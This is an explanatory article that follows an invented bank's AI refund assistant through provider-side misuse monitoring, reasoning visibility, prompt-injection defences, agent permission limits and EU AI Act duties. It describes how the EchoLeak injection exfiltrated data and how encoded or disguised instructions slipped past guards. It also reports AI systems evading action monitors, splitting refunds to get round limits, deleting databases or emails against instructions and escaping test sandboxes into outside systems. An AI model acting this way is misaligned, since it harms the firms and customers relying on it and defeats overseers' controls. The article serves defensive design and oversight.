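The coding assistant's inputs and outputs go into the bank's storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud platform keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't mention sampling. Analysing everything in the window would give the system a better chance of connecting the thief's 20 requests than analysing a sample, but the bank would have to store and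 protect much more text. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the cloud platform bills the bank for storage and for reading and moving the data.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an incident file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case (unrelated to the structured arguments that RobotCorp's experts needed). The file contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff can fetch it from storage or through an API and then look up the conversations themselves.

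The cloud arrangement determines who runs the safeguards. On Bedrock, Amazon operates them, and the data never leaves Amazon's environment. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, but the bank can still keep the records in its own Amazon account. A bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement described keeping custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection, which doesn't quite match the arrangement on Bedrock.

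The two companies differ most in what they say the developer learns. OpenAI receives a category and a severity for each alert. Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there", and its announcement doesn't mention any signal to Anthropic. In August, Gogia had said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic had given up the content for these customers and, by its own description, may have given up the alert too.

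Critics can fairly ask whether either system deserves the name zero data retention. Popular AI argued that whether a mandatory copy exists is a separate question from where it is kept. For the invented bank, the answer depends on why it objected. If it didn't want another company holding customers' account details, both designs solve the problem. If it wanted as few copies as possible, both make things worse, because its own security staff must now protect up to 30 days of AI traffic in a new place.

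### If the customer is careless, or is the attacker

The thief with four stolen logins is the easiest case for these designs. The bank is the victim and wants to know about the theft. It can also tell at once whether its programmers made the requests, while a reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI would have to ask the bank.

The bank might not review the flags, though. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and this work now falls to the customer. Alerts could go to a mailbox that nobody reads, like the platform's enquiries to the engineer who had left. If staff take five weeks to open an alert, the evidence may also have expired. The bank should name the person who handles alerts, copy the relevant records as soon as an alert arrives, and ask its supplier to send a test alert to check that the whole path works.

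OpenAI's system lets the company act on a severe alert itself, even if a careless customer ignores it. But OpenAI would have to rely on a label such as "cyber misuse, high severity", which could describe the thief or the bank's own penetration testers. Since harmful sessions are rare, most alerts may well be mistaken. OpenAI would have to either risk cutting off an honest bank or accept the bank's explanation without being able to check it.

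A worse case is a customer that sets up an account to misuse the model. A front company posing as a security firm would receive the alerts about its own attacks and learn which behaviour had triggered them. It would also control the storage and might delete the records, though OpenAI's index should at least make a missing record noticeable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some safeguards against this. Both decide which customers are eligible for zero retention, and a large bank is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous account. They also still check single requests. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it can then keep flagged content and have people read it. But it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, so an attacker would know when to stop. Anthropic can also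 withdraw the interim zero-retention arrangement in response to misuse, but only if it learns of the misuse.

Neither company explains in its announcement whether its analysis can connect accounts belonging to different customers. If the thief used one login from the invented bank and three from other firms, each firm's records would contain only part of the attack. A developer that held all the traffic could compare the parts, but nobody could if the analysis ran separately within each customer's storage.

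### One attack under four regimes

The table compares what would happen to the attack made with four stolen logins at one bank. The last column instead covers the case where the bank itself is responsible for the requests.

| Who holds the records | Who could connect the four accounts | Who could read the requests later | If the bank neglects its alerts | If the bank is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
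| Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | It would get none about the pattern | Only checks on single requests stand in its way |
| The developer | The developer, which could also compare other customers' traffic | A few approved reviewers, after a flag | The developer can investigate and suspend the accounts | The developer can read the evidence and cut off the bank |
| The bank, with the developer's analysis | The developer's software | The bank's staff | OpenAI can act on category and severity; Anthropic's flag may go no further | OpenAI has only a label to act on; Anthropic's flag goes to the attacker |
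| The bank alone | The bank, if it has built its own analysis | The bank's staff | The attack continues | Nobody outside finds out |

On Bedrock, Amazon takes the developer's place in the second and third rows.

Developer-held records give the strongest protection against a dishonest customer, and a developer has good reason to insist on them when a stranger wants a model skilled at hacking. For a supervised bank, the greater danger is a thief or a rogue employee, and the bank's own staff can judge an alert faster and more accurately than the developer can. It is therefore reasonable for the bank to keep the records and let the developer's software analyse them. This arrangement would be more reassuring if Anthropic also received a bare signal, as OpenAI does, so that an alert the bank left unread could still be followed up.

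The bank needs its own analysis in any case. The developer's software screens for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and may not detect that six customers have uploaded the same forged refund letter. The bank can detect this by comparing the uploads with its ledger, which neither the developer nor the platform can see.

For the customer assistant, the bank could avoid most of the problem by choosing a model that the rule doesn't cover. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't on Anthropic's list, so an eligible bank can use it under ordinary zero retention. But Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention in any workspace where people can use a covered model. An engineer who wants to try Fable should use a separate workspace, or the assistant could lose its zero retention.

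### Who can read the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a problem that its actions alone do not, as in the coding test where Kimi-K3 noted the risk to customers' data and then went ahead.

A product builder often can't see a model's reasoning in full. OpenAI has withheld the full text since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, partly for competitive reasons, and provides summaries instead. Anthropic has returned summaries since its Claude 4 models in 2025. A competitor could otherwise use the full text to train its own model. Builders who run a downloadable model can normally read everything it writes.

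The harness may still have to carry the hidden text from one request to the next. For customers with zero retention, OpenAI can return the reasoning encrypted, and the harness sends it back with the next request. The invented bank would then store part of its assistant's record without being able to read it.

A summary can leave out the sentence a reviewer needs. Suppose the assistant pays the furniture shop's customer £480 after reasoning, "The letter says approved. I can't find an approval number, but my instructions are to pay promptly." The summary might be "Reviewed the customer's letter and processed the refund." That is accurate, but the bank's reviewer wouldn't learn from it that the assistant couldn't find an approval number.

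Only a company that runs the model can check the full reasoning as the model produces it. On Bedrock that company is Amazon, so any such check would have to be part of the software Amazon operates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements of their new systems cover prompts, responses and activity data, but not reasoning. The bank should ask whether anything checks the full reasoning on the platform it uses, and whether an alert would include what was found.

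Even a monitor with full access to a model's reasoning can rely on it less than before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out how, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A monitor could therefore read every word and find nothing wrong because the model didn't write out the important steps or deliberately kept them out.

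UK AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions, which is roughly the position of a builder who gets summaries. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded such a monitor more often than earlier ones. Because the models were told to escape, the result is evidence of what they can do but doesn't show how often they would try it in a bank. UK AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

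Developers therefore have good grounds to keep monitoring a model's reasoning while it still helps, but the bank shouldn't treat a harmless-looking summary as evidence that a refund was justified. It can check the approval number in its disputes system and the payment in its ledger, both of which it can read in full.

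## Limiting what the product can reach and do

The invented bank can find a wrongful refund in its ledger after paying it, but it can also use ordinary code to restrict which refunds the ledger will pay. If the ledger rejects every refund above £50 from the assistant, the limit holds whether the model misread a letter, a criminal forged one, or a new version of the model has a tendency nobody has noticed. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) calls such a control deterministic, because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail even if other parts of the system are unpredictable. Classifiers and carefully worded system prompts are probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

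### Where instructions and data meet

A well-written program sends commands and customers' data to a database separately, so nobody can trigger a command by typing one into the surname field. A language model has no equivalent separation: it receives instructions and data as one input, and training only makes it more likely to follow some parts than others.

The furniture shop's letter was ordinary, and the model is useful because it follows written instructions. The fault arose where the harness passed the letter to the model. Microsoft therefore advises builders to assume that prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit its effects.

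Marking outside text helps the model distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft's technique, called spotlighting, puts random markers around the text, inserts a symbol between its words, or encodes all of it. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything marked in this way. The model may still follow instructions in the marked text, so spotlighting is a probabilistic defence too.

### EchoLeak

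In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files. The instructions led the model to put private information into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically, as it would to load a picture. The attacker received the information without the employee clicking on anything.

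*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes gaps in three of Copilot's defences. A classifier that looked for injected instructions missed the attacker's email because it was worded like a request to a person. A filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. The app loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request. The list of approved sites was a deterministic control, and it failed because one entry allowed far more than loading Microsoft's own pictures.

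*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for such leaks: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. An email assistant can hardly work without the first two, so the third is usually the easiest to remove. The invented bank's assistant also reads private records and customers' uploads, so its app should show replies as plain text and never load pictures or links from them.

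Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

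Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing these links and pictures from outside content. It also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's input in some situations, which makes Copilot less useful when one of those messages matters. Neither change relies on the model to recognise a malicious instruction. Microsoft's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database classes the flaw as injection into a "downstream component", a category for faults in what one part of a system passes to another.

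### Guards that read the text

Builders can add a separate guard to screen what an agent reads. In their comparison of models and harnesses, Yao and colleagues tested five detectors on 300 malicious cases and 300 matching harmless ones.

| Detector | What it examines | Malicious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input text | 40 | 31 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input text | 55 | 21 |
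| AgentDoG | The agent's steps | 167 | 8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Files and add-ons | 159 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Files and add-ons | 270 | 90 |

The two guards that read only input text let 260 and 245 of the 300 malicious cases through. Their makers had trained them to classify text, but the danger of "Refund approved, please process today" depends on what the system that reads it can do. The other detectors caught more of the malicious cases, although Cisco's scanner also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. The experiment measured only detection, so it doesn't show how much harm each detector would prevent in use.

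In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that fits around any chat model. It adds keyword rules, extra safety instructions, markers around outside text and a check on the output. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the harness cut successful injections from 8% to 0%, but the test had only 25 injection items, so 8% is about two items. With GPT-5.3-Codex, injections fell from 24% to 16%, while successful harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. None of the before-and-after differences in the experiment was statistically significant.

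Khan and colleagues later found that their AI judge had counted a summary that only mentioned an embedded instruction as obeying it. They corrected the judge and ran new items. GPT-5.3-Codex then followed no injections with or without the harness, and Haiku's rate fell from 10% to 0%. In a further run on six models, markers around outside text were enough to stop every injection. The full harness significantly reduced unsafe responses only on the two weakest models, and those were two results among 18 tests. The bank should therefore mark uploaded letters as data, which takes almost no effort, and test whether further protections help its own model.

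A guard can also fail because it checks the data in a different form from the one the agent uses. In one of Yao and colleagues' cases, an attacker hid encoded instructions in the memo field of a ledger record. The harness checked the encoded text and let it pass. The model then decoded the text as part of its task, and the agent created an unauthorised file.

Enmo's keyword rules had the same weakness. They flagged 38.7% of attacks in plain text but only 0.4% after simple disguises, such as swapping letters for look-alike characters. Converting the text to a standard form before checking it raised the figure to 45.8%. When the rules missed an attack, the harness also sent the model a message saying that no sign of harm had been detected and that the model should complete the task. With disguised attacks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks in the harness and none without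 it. Each rate is based on only 25 tasks, but rewording the message reduced the 16% to zero, so a harness shouldn't tell a model to proceed just because it detected no harm.

The invented bank could make this mistake with a scanned letter if its guard read text extracted from the file while the model read an image of the page. The bank should convert each upload once and give the guard and the model the same version. It should also check the refund call itself, because by then the amount and account are plain values that the ledger will use unchanged.

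### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies should treat every frontier model as an insider risk. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies already verify the identity of powerful employees, limit their privileges, log their activity and contain what they can reach. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model itself, and he warns that using one model to watch another can create "nested black boxes".

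Microsoft benefits from this argument because it sells software for controlling AI, but the argument would hold even if it didn't. If anything, the comparison with employees understates the risk. A clerk who misunderstood a rule would need days to pay 200 wrong refunds, and a colleague might notice. The bank's assistant, which the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter, could pay them within minutes in 200 separate conversations.

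Nadella adds that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for what a model does on its behalf. The product builder also has a practical reason to set the limits, because the model's developer can't know whether a file is a spare copy or the only record of a mortgage, or whether a refund tool pays £5 or £5,000. The bank knows that it can often recover a mistaken refund from a customer's account but can't take back a leaked address.

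| Control | At the invented bank | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The assistant can read the logged-in customer's records and request refunds, but can't change an address | A tool that can do more than its name suggests |
| Separate credentials | The assistant has its own account at the ledger | Another program that uses the same account |
| Isolated execution | Code that opens uploads has no internet access and no passwords | A forgotten connection to another system |
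| Spending and rate limits | £50 per refund, 200 refunds a day | Several small refunds for one large charge |
| Human approval | Staff decide on larger refunds | Approval out of habit |
| Logs | The ledger and tools record every call, where the assistant can't edit the record | Nobody reads them |
| Stop switch | A duty manager can block the assistant's payments mid-conversation | Other work that depends on the same account |

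*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model without write access can't damage files the way a model with write access can. It also cites a case in which an agent reportedly deleted the live database of a company, PocketOS, and its backups through the same cloud access. A separate credential for the backups could have saved them. In another case the paper cites, an agent began deleting a researcher's emails despite an instruction to wait for her approval. The instruction was text in the model's input, and no code enforced it.

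Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured. Lu and Bengio recount that in July 2026, supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI reached outside systems, so the bank must also test its isolation. It could run a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach the internet, the ledger and stored passwords, and raises an alarm if it succeeds. For logs, Lu and Bengio suggest sending copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agent can't write to.

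### A limit of £10,000

Suppose the bank lowers the assistant's refund limit from £500 to £50, allows at most 200 refunds a day, and has a member of staff review them every day. The most it can lose directly before a review is:

200 × £50 = £10,000

This bound would hold even if every refund were wrong, whereas an estimate of expected losses depends on how often the model makes mistakes, which the bank knows only roughly.

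The bound depends on when the count resets. If it resets at midnight and staff review the previous day's refunds at 9 a.m., the assistant could pay 200 wrong refunds on Monday and another 200 early on Tuesday, losing £20,000. If nobody works at the weekend, wrong refunds paid between Friday and Monday's review could reach £40,000. The bank can keep the bound at £10,000 by having the ledger release the next 200 refunds only after a reviewer signs off the last 200, though some customers would then wait longer for their money.

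The ledger should also count the refunds. If the harness counts them, the count might be 199 in two simultaneous conversations, and the assistant might pay the 200th refund in both.

A limit on each refund doesn't prevent the assistant from splitting a larger one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when denied permission. If the ledger rejected a £480 refund, the model might request ten refunds of £48, each within the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The total would still be at most £10,000, but the ledger should also limit the total it refunds for each disputed charge.

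A refund limit caps only the money paid out by mistake. It would not prevent the product from showing a customer someone else's records, which could cost the bank far more.

### When approval becomes a habit

Refunds above £50 go to staff, so they fall outside the £10,000. Whether that is safe depends on how carefully staff read each request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably safe to approve, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own work was not at stake, and people may be more careful when it is.

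Suppose the assistant sends staff 60 larger refunds a day to approve, and 20 of them, worth £400 each, rest on forged letters. If staff caught only 5% of the forgeries, like the testers late in a session, the bank would pay 19 of the 20 and lose £7,600 a day on top of the £10,000. The true rate could be much better or worse, because approving refunds isn't the same task as approving commands, but the bank needs a daily limit on approved refunds either way. The staff who do the daily review can tire in the same way. A reviewer who signs off 200 refunds a day without reading them could let through £200,000 over 20 working days.

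Approval prompts often give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who first wrote standing rules blocked those seven at a rate 20 percentage points lower than participants who were asked to approve each action. The rule-writers had mostly postponed the decision, choosing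 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative commercial agents often offer to asking the user is letting another model decide. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. But Anthropic still recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

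The bank can send staff fewer approval requests by relying on limits for small refunds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, but notes that this is secure only if the sandbox is configured correctly. For larger refunds, staff should see the amount, the disputed charge and the approval record from the bank's own systems instead of the model's summary. Their approval should apply only to that amount and account. The bank can also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally adding a harmless test case with an obvious error to the queue. If staff miss most of these, the bank should send fewer requests or stop counting approval as a safeguard.

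### One credential for two jobs

Suppose the programmers saved time by giving the refund tool the same ledger credential as the complaints team's software, a credential that allows payments of up to £5,000. The ledger can't distinguish the two programs, so the refund tool's own code must enforce the £50 limit and the daily count. If an injected instruction leads the agent to run a script that finds the credential, the script can request payments directly from the ledger. Three payments of £5,000 would exceed the supposed maximum, and the refund tool wouldn't count them.

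The shared credential also makes the logs and the stop switch less useful. The ledger records payments from both programs under one name, so the daily reviewer can't easily find the assistant's. A manager who suspects a fault can't block the credential without also stopping the complaints team's payments, and may hesitate for an hour while the losses grow.

The bank should therefore give the assistant its own ledger account, with the £50 and 200-a-day limits attached to the account. A stolen credential would then be subject to the same limits as the assistant, and the manager could block it without affecting anyone else. The bank should practise the block on a test account while a refund is under way, to confirm that it also stops payments in open conversations.

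## Dividing legal duties between model developer and product builder

The bank controls the refund limits and the stop switch, but the developer built the model that treated "Refund approved" as an instruction. If the bank pays the furniture shop's customer £480 by mistake, the bank and the developer can each blame the other. The European Union's AI Act tries to set out their legal duties in advance.

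The invented bank charges in pounds, so it is presumably British, but the Act can still apply to it. The marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. This example therefore assumes that the customer lives in Ireland.

### When a model becomes a system

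The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that builders can integrate into many kinds of software. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based" system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the law, adds that a model is not a system on its own and needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become one (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

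The recital doesn't specify how much software is enough. A bare API has no user interface, but a programmer can still get decisions out of it. The bank's assistant is an easier case, because it has an interface, tools and access to accounts.

A "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, or that builds a system for its own use. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. The bank is probably both the provider and the deployer of its assistant, while the developer is the provider of the model. OpenAI supplies both the model and the product for ChatGPT, so it has the provider duties for both.

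The cloud platform is harder to classify. The Act defines a "distributor" as a company that makes an AI system available, and a platform that sells access to a model on its own doesn't clearly do that.

### What the developer owes the bank

Since August 2, 2025, developers have had duties to the companies that build on their models. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and to provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers must give builders a separate, less detailed set of documents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that these must give a builder a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable it to meet its own obligations.

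*Annex XII*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the acceptable-use policy, the form and maximum size of inputs, and what a builder needs to integrate the model. They don't include how often the model follows instructions in an uploaded letter. The bank could argue that this tendency is a "limitation", but the annex doesn't entitle it to a figure, so the bank would still have to measure the failure rate itself.

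If a developer refuses to hand over the documents, the bank can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of the Act's rules for models, but a model misreading a letter is not necessarily such a breach.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mistaken refunds are far less serious, so these duties don't protect the bank from forged letters.

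### What the bank owes depends on the use

The bank's main duty for its current assistant is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, a rule that took effect on August 2, 2026. The bank must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

Much heavier duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Suppose the bank gives the assistant a tool for deciding whether a customer can have a larger overdraft. The assistant would then be judging creditworthiness, so the bank would need risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight that meet the Act's requirements, and would have to report serious incidents. The model would be the same, and its developer might not know about the new use.

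In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through amendments in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
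| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

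A bank that launches its overdraft tool before December 2, 2027 gets a further concession, because the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only once its design changes significantly. The amendments don't settle whether replacing the model counts as such a change. It probably should, since experiments that ran several models in the same harness found large differences in behaviour. But developers replace their models every few months, and a bank could reasonably ask whether each minor version ends the concession.

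The amendments also strengthened the duty of a high-risk system's provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Authorities will be able to fine companies that don't. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and to allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may make that change.

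These rules come closest to requiring the written conditions of use in a component safety case. From December 2027, they would help the bank with its overdraft tool but not with the refund tool, which can already lose money today.

### When a builder becomes a model developer

A builder that retrains a model may take on some of the developer's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines ask whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they compare the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original:

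computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

Suppose the bank downloads a model that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, and trains all of it further on 200 million tokens of old customer conversations. Each token takes about the same computation as in the original training, so the bank has used about 0.002% of the original computation. It would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Even then, the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits the bank's new obligations to the modification.

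If a builder can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The threshold spares ordinary builders much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. In the experiment with insecure code, a small amount of further training made GPT-4o give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A builder could also remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the computation used to train it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat such a builder as a model provider.

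Prompts, tools and harnesses involve no training, so under this test a builder can add any amount of capability through them without becoming a model provider. Goemans and colleagues were worried about this kind of gain. But according to the European Commission's guidance on agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic risk under the Act. That designation places the extra duties on the model's developer, even if someone else built the harness.

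### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as products whose maker developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other products. If the Claude app followed an instruction hidden in a letter, the case would go to the AI Office. The same fault in the bank's assistant would go to an authority in Ireland, which could order changes to the assistant but not to the model. For high-risk systems used in financial services, the national authority is normally the financial supervisor.

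Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, get access to a model for testing, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission (2026) describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. Developers now have more reason to cooperate. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that blocking an evaluation is now "finable on its own". The Next Web also reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, after months of requests.

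The first big test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

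On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the law cover a test that escapes?

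Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests.

The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well, even though the organisations that the agents attacked were real. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Neither company meant its agents to leave the simulation.

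The date of release may matter more, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model goes on the market. It therefore offers little protection for tests of a model already available to customers. The lawyers have a stronger case for an unreleased model, but the Commission could reply that some duties begin before release, since a developer must notify it on learning that a model in development will be among the most advanced. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would suit the law's purpose, because a model skilled at hacking can do damage before it is on sale, but it is harder to reconcile with the exclusion's wording. No court has ruled on the question.

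The invented bank had no part in these tests, but their outcome could affect it. If the Commission restricted or withdrew a model, every product in the EU that used the model would lose it, including those that had never caused trouble.

### Eighteen days without a model

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, including a classifier that blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

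Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and US rules can treat giving it to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. To keep the models available only to Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. In its own app, it might have an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, none of which establishes nationality. It usually doesn't know who the end users are when they reach the models through its API, and it can't see the traffic on Amazon Bedrock.

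Product builders couldn't easily have done the sorting either. The hypothetical bank checked its customers' identity documents when they opened their accounts, but it may not have recorded their nationality, and its calls to the model don't include that information. It would also have had to check its own programmers. Separating users this way would have taken thousands of companies months, but the order took effect immediately.

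At 5,000 conversations a day, 18 days without a model would affect 90,000 of the bank's conversations. If staff took over and spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 830 extra hours a day, the work of more than 100 people. The bank therefore needs a substitute that it has already tested, preferably from another developer, because an order may cover several models from one company. A downloaded model on the bank's own computers would be harder for a supplier to withdraw, although the bank would still have to obey any order that applied to it directly.

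The fallback in Anthropic's API is not enough for this, because it is meant for blocked requests and may not work once the first model has been withdrawn.

The bank should keep a separate system prompt for the substitute, because instructions that correct one model's habits can make another perform worse. It should run its most serious test cases on the substitute every month. On the day of a switch, it could turn off the refund tool and limit the assistant to answering questions until staff have checked the first few hundred conversations. Conversations already under way may have to restart from their visible text, since another developer's model can't read the encrypted reasoning that the harness has stored. The bank should also reserve capacity in advance, because many other companies would be switching at the same time and there might not be enough available to buy that day.

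### A law for developers and lawsuits over products

American states are placing duties on both model developers and product builders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each such model before releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

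The law places no duties on the hypothetical bank because the bank doesn't train frontier models. The law expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, whereas the EU's AI Act has a disputed exclusion on this point.

Lawsuits usually follow an injury. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and their complaints describe users whose delusions the chatbot encouraged. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. No court has ruled on these allegations.

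California's law can require a report even if nobody has been hurt, but it doesn't compensate a family whose child was harmed. A lawsuit might, but only after a long argument about what caused the harm. The states in these suits have an advantage that a customer of the bank would lack, because OpenAI both trained the model and built the product and so can't blame another company for either.

The law is much less clear when two companies are involved. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's death, and also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed the underlying technology. A federal judge in Florida allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. This early ruling didn't establish that Google was liable, but it means a developer can't count on being dismissed from a case just because another company's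 name was on the product.

### Who answers for the £480

| Event at the invented bank | Who must report it | Who answers for it first |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays £480 that the bank doesn't owe | Nobody, under the AI Act | The bank, which bears the loss |
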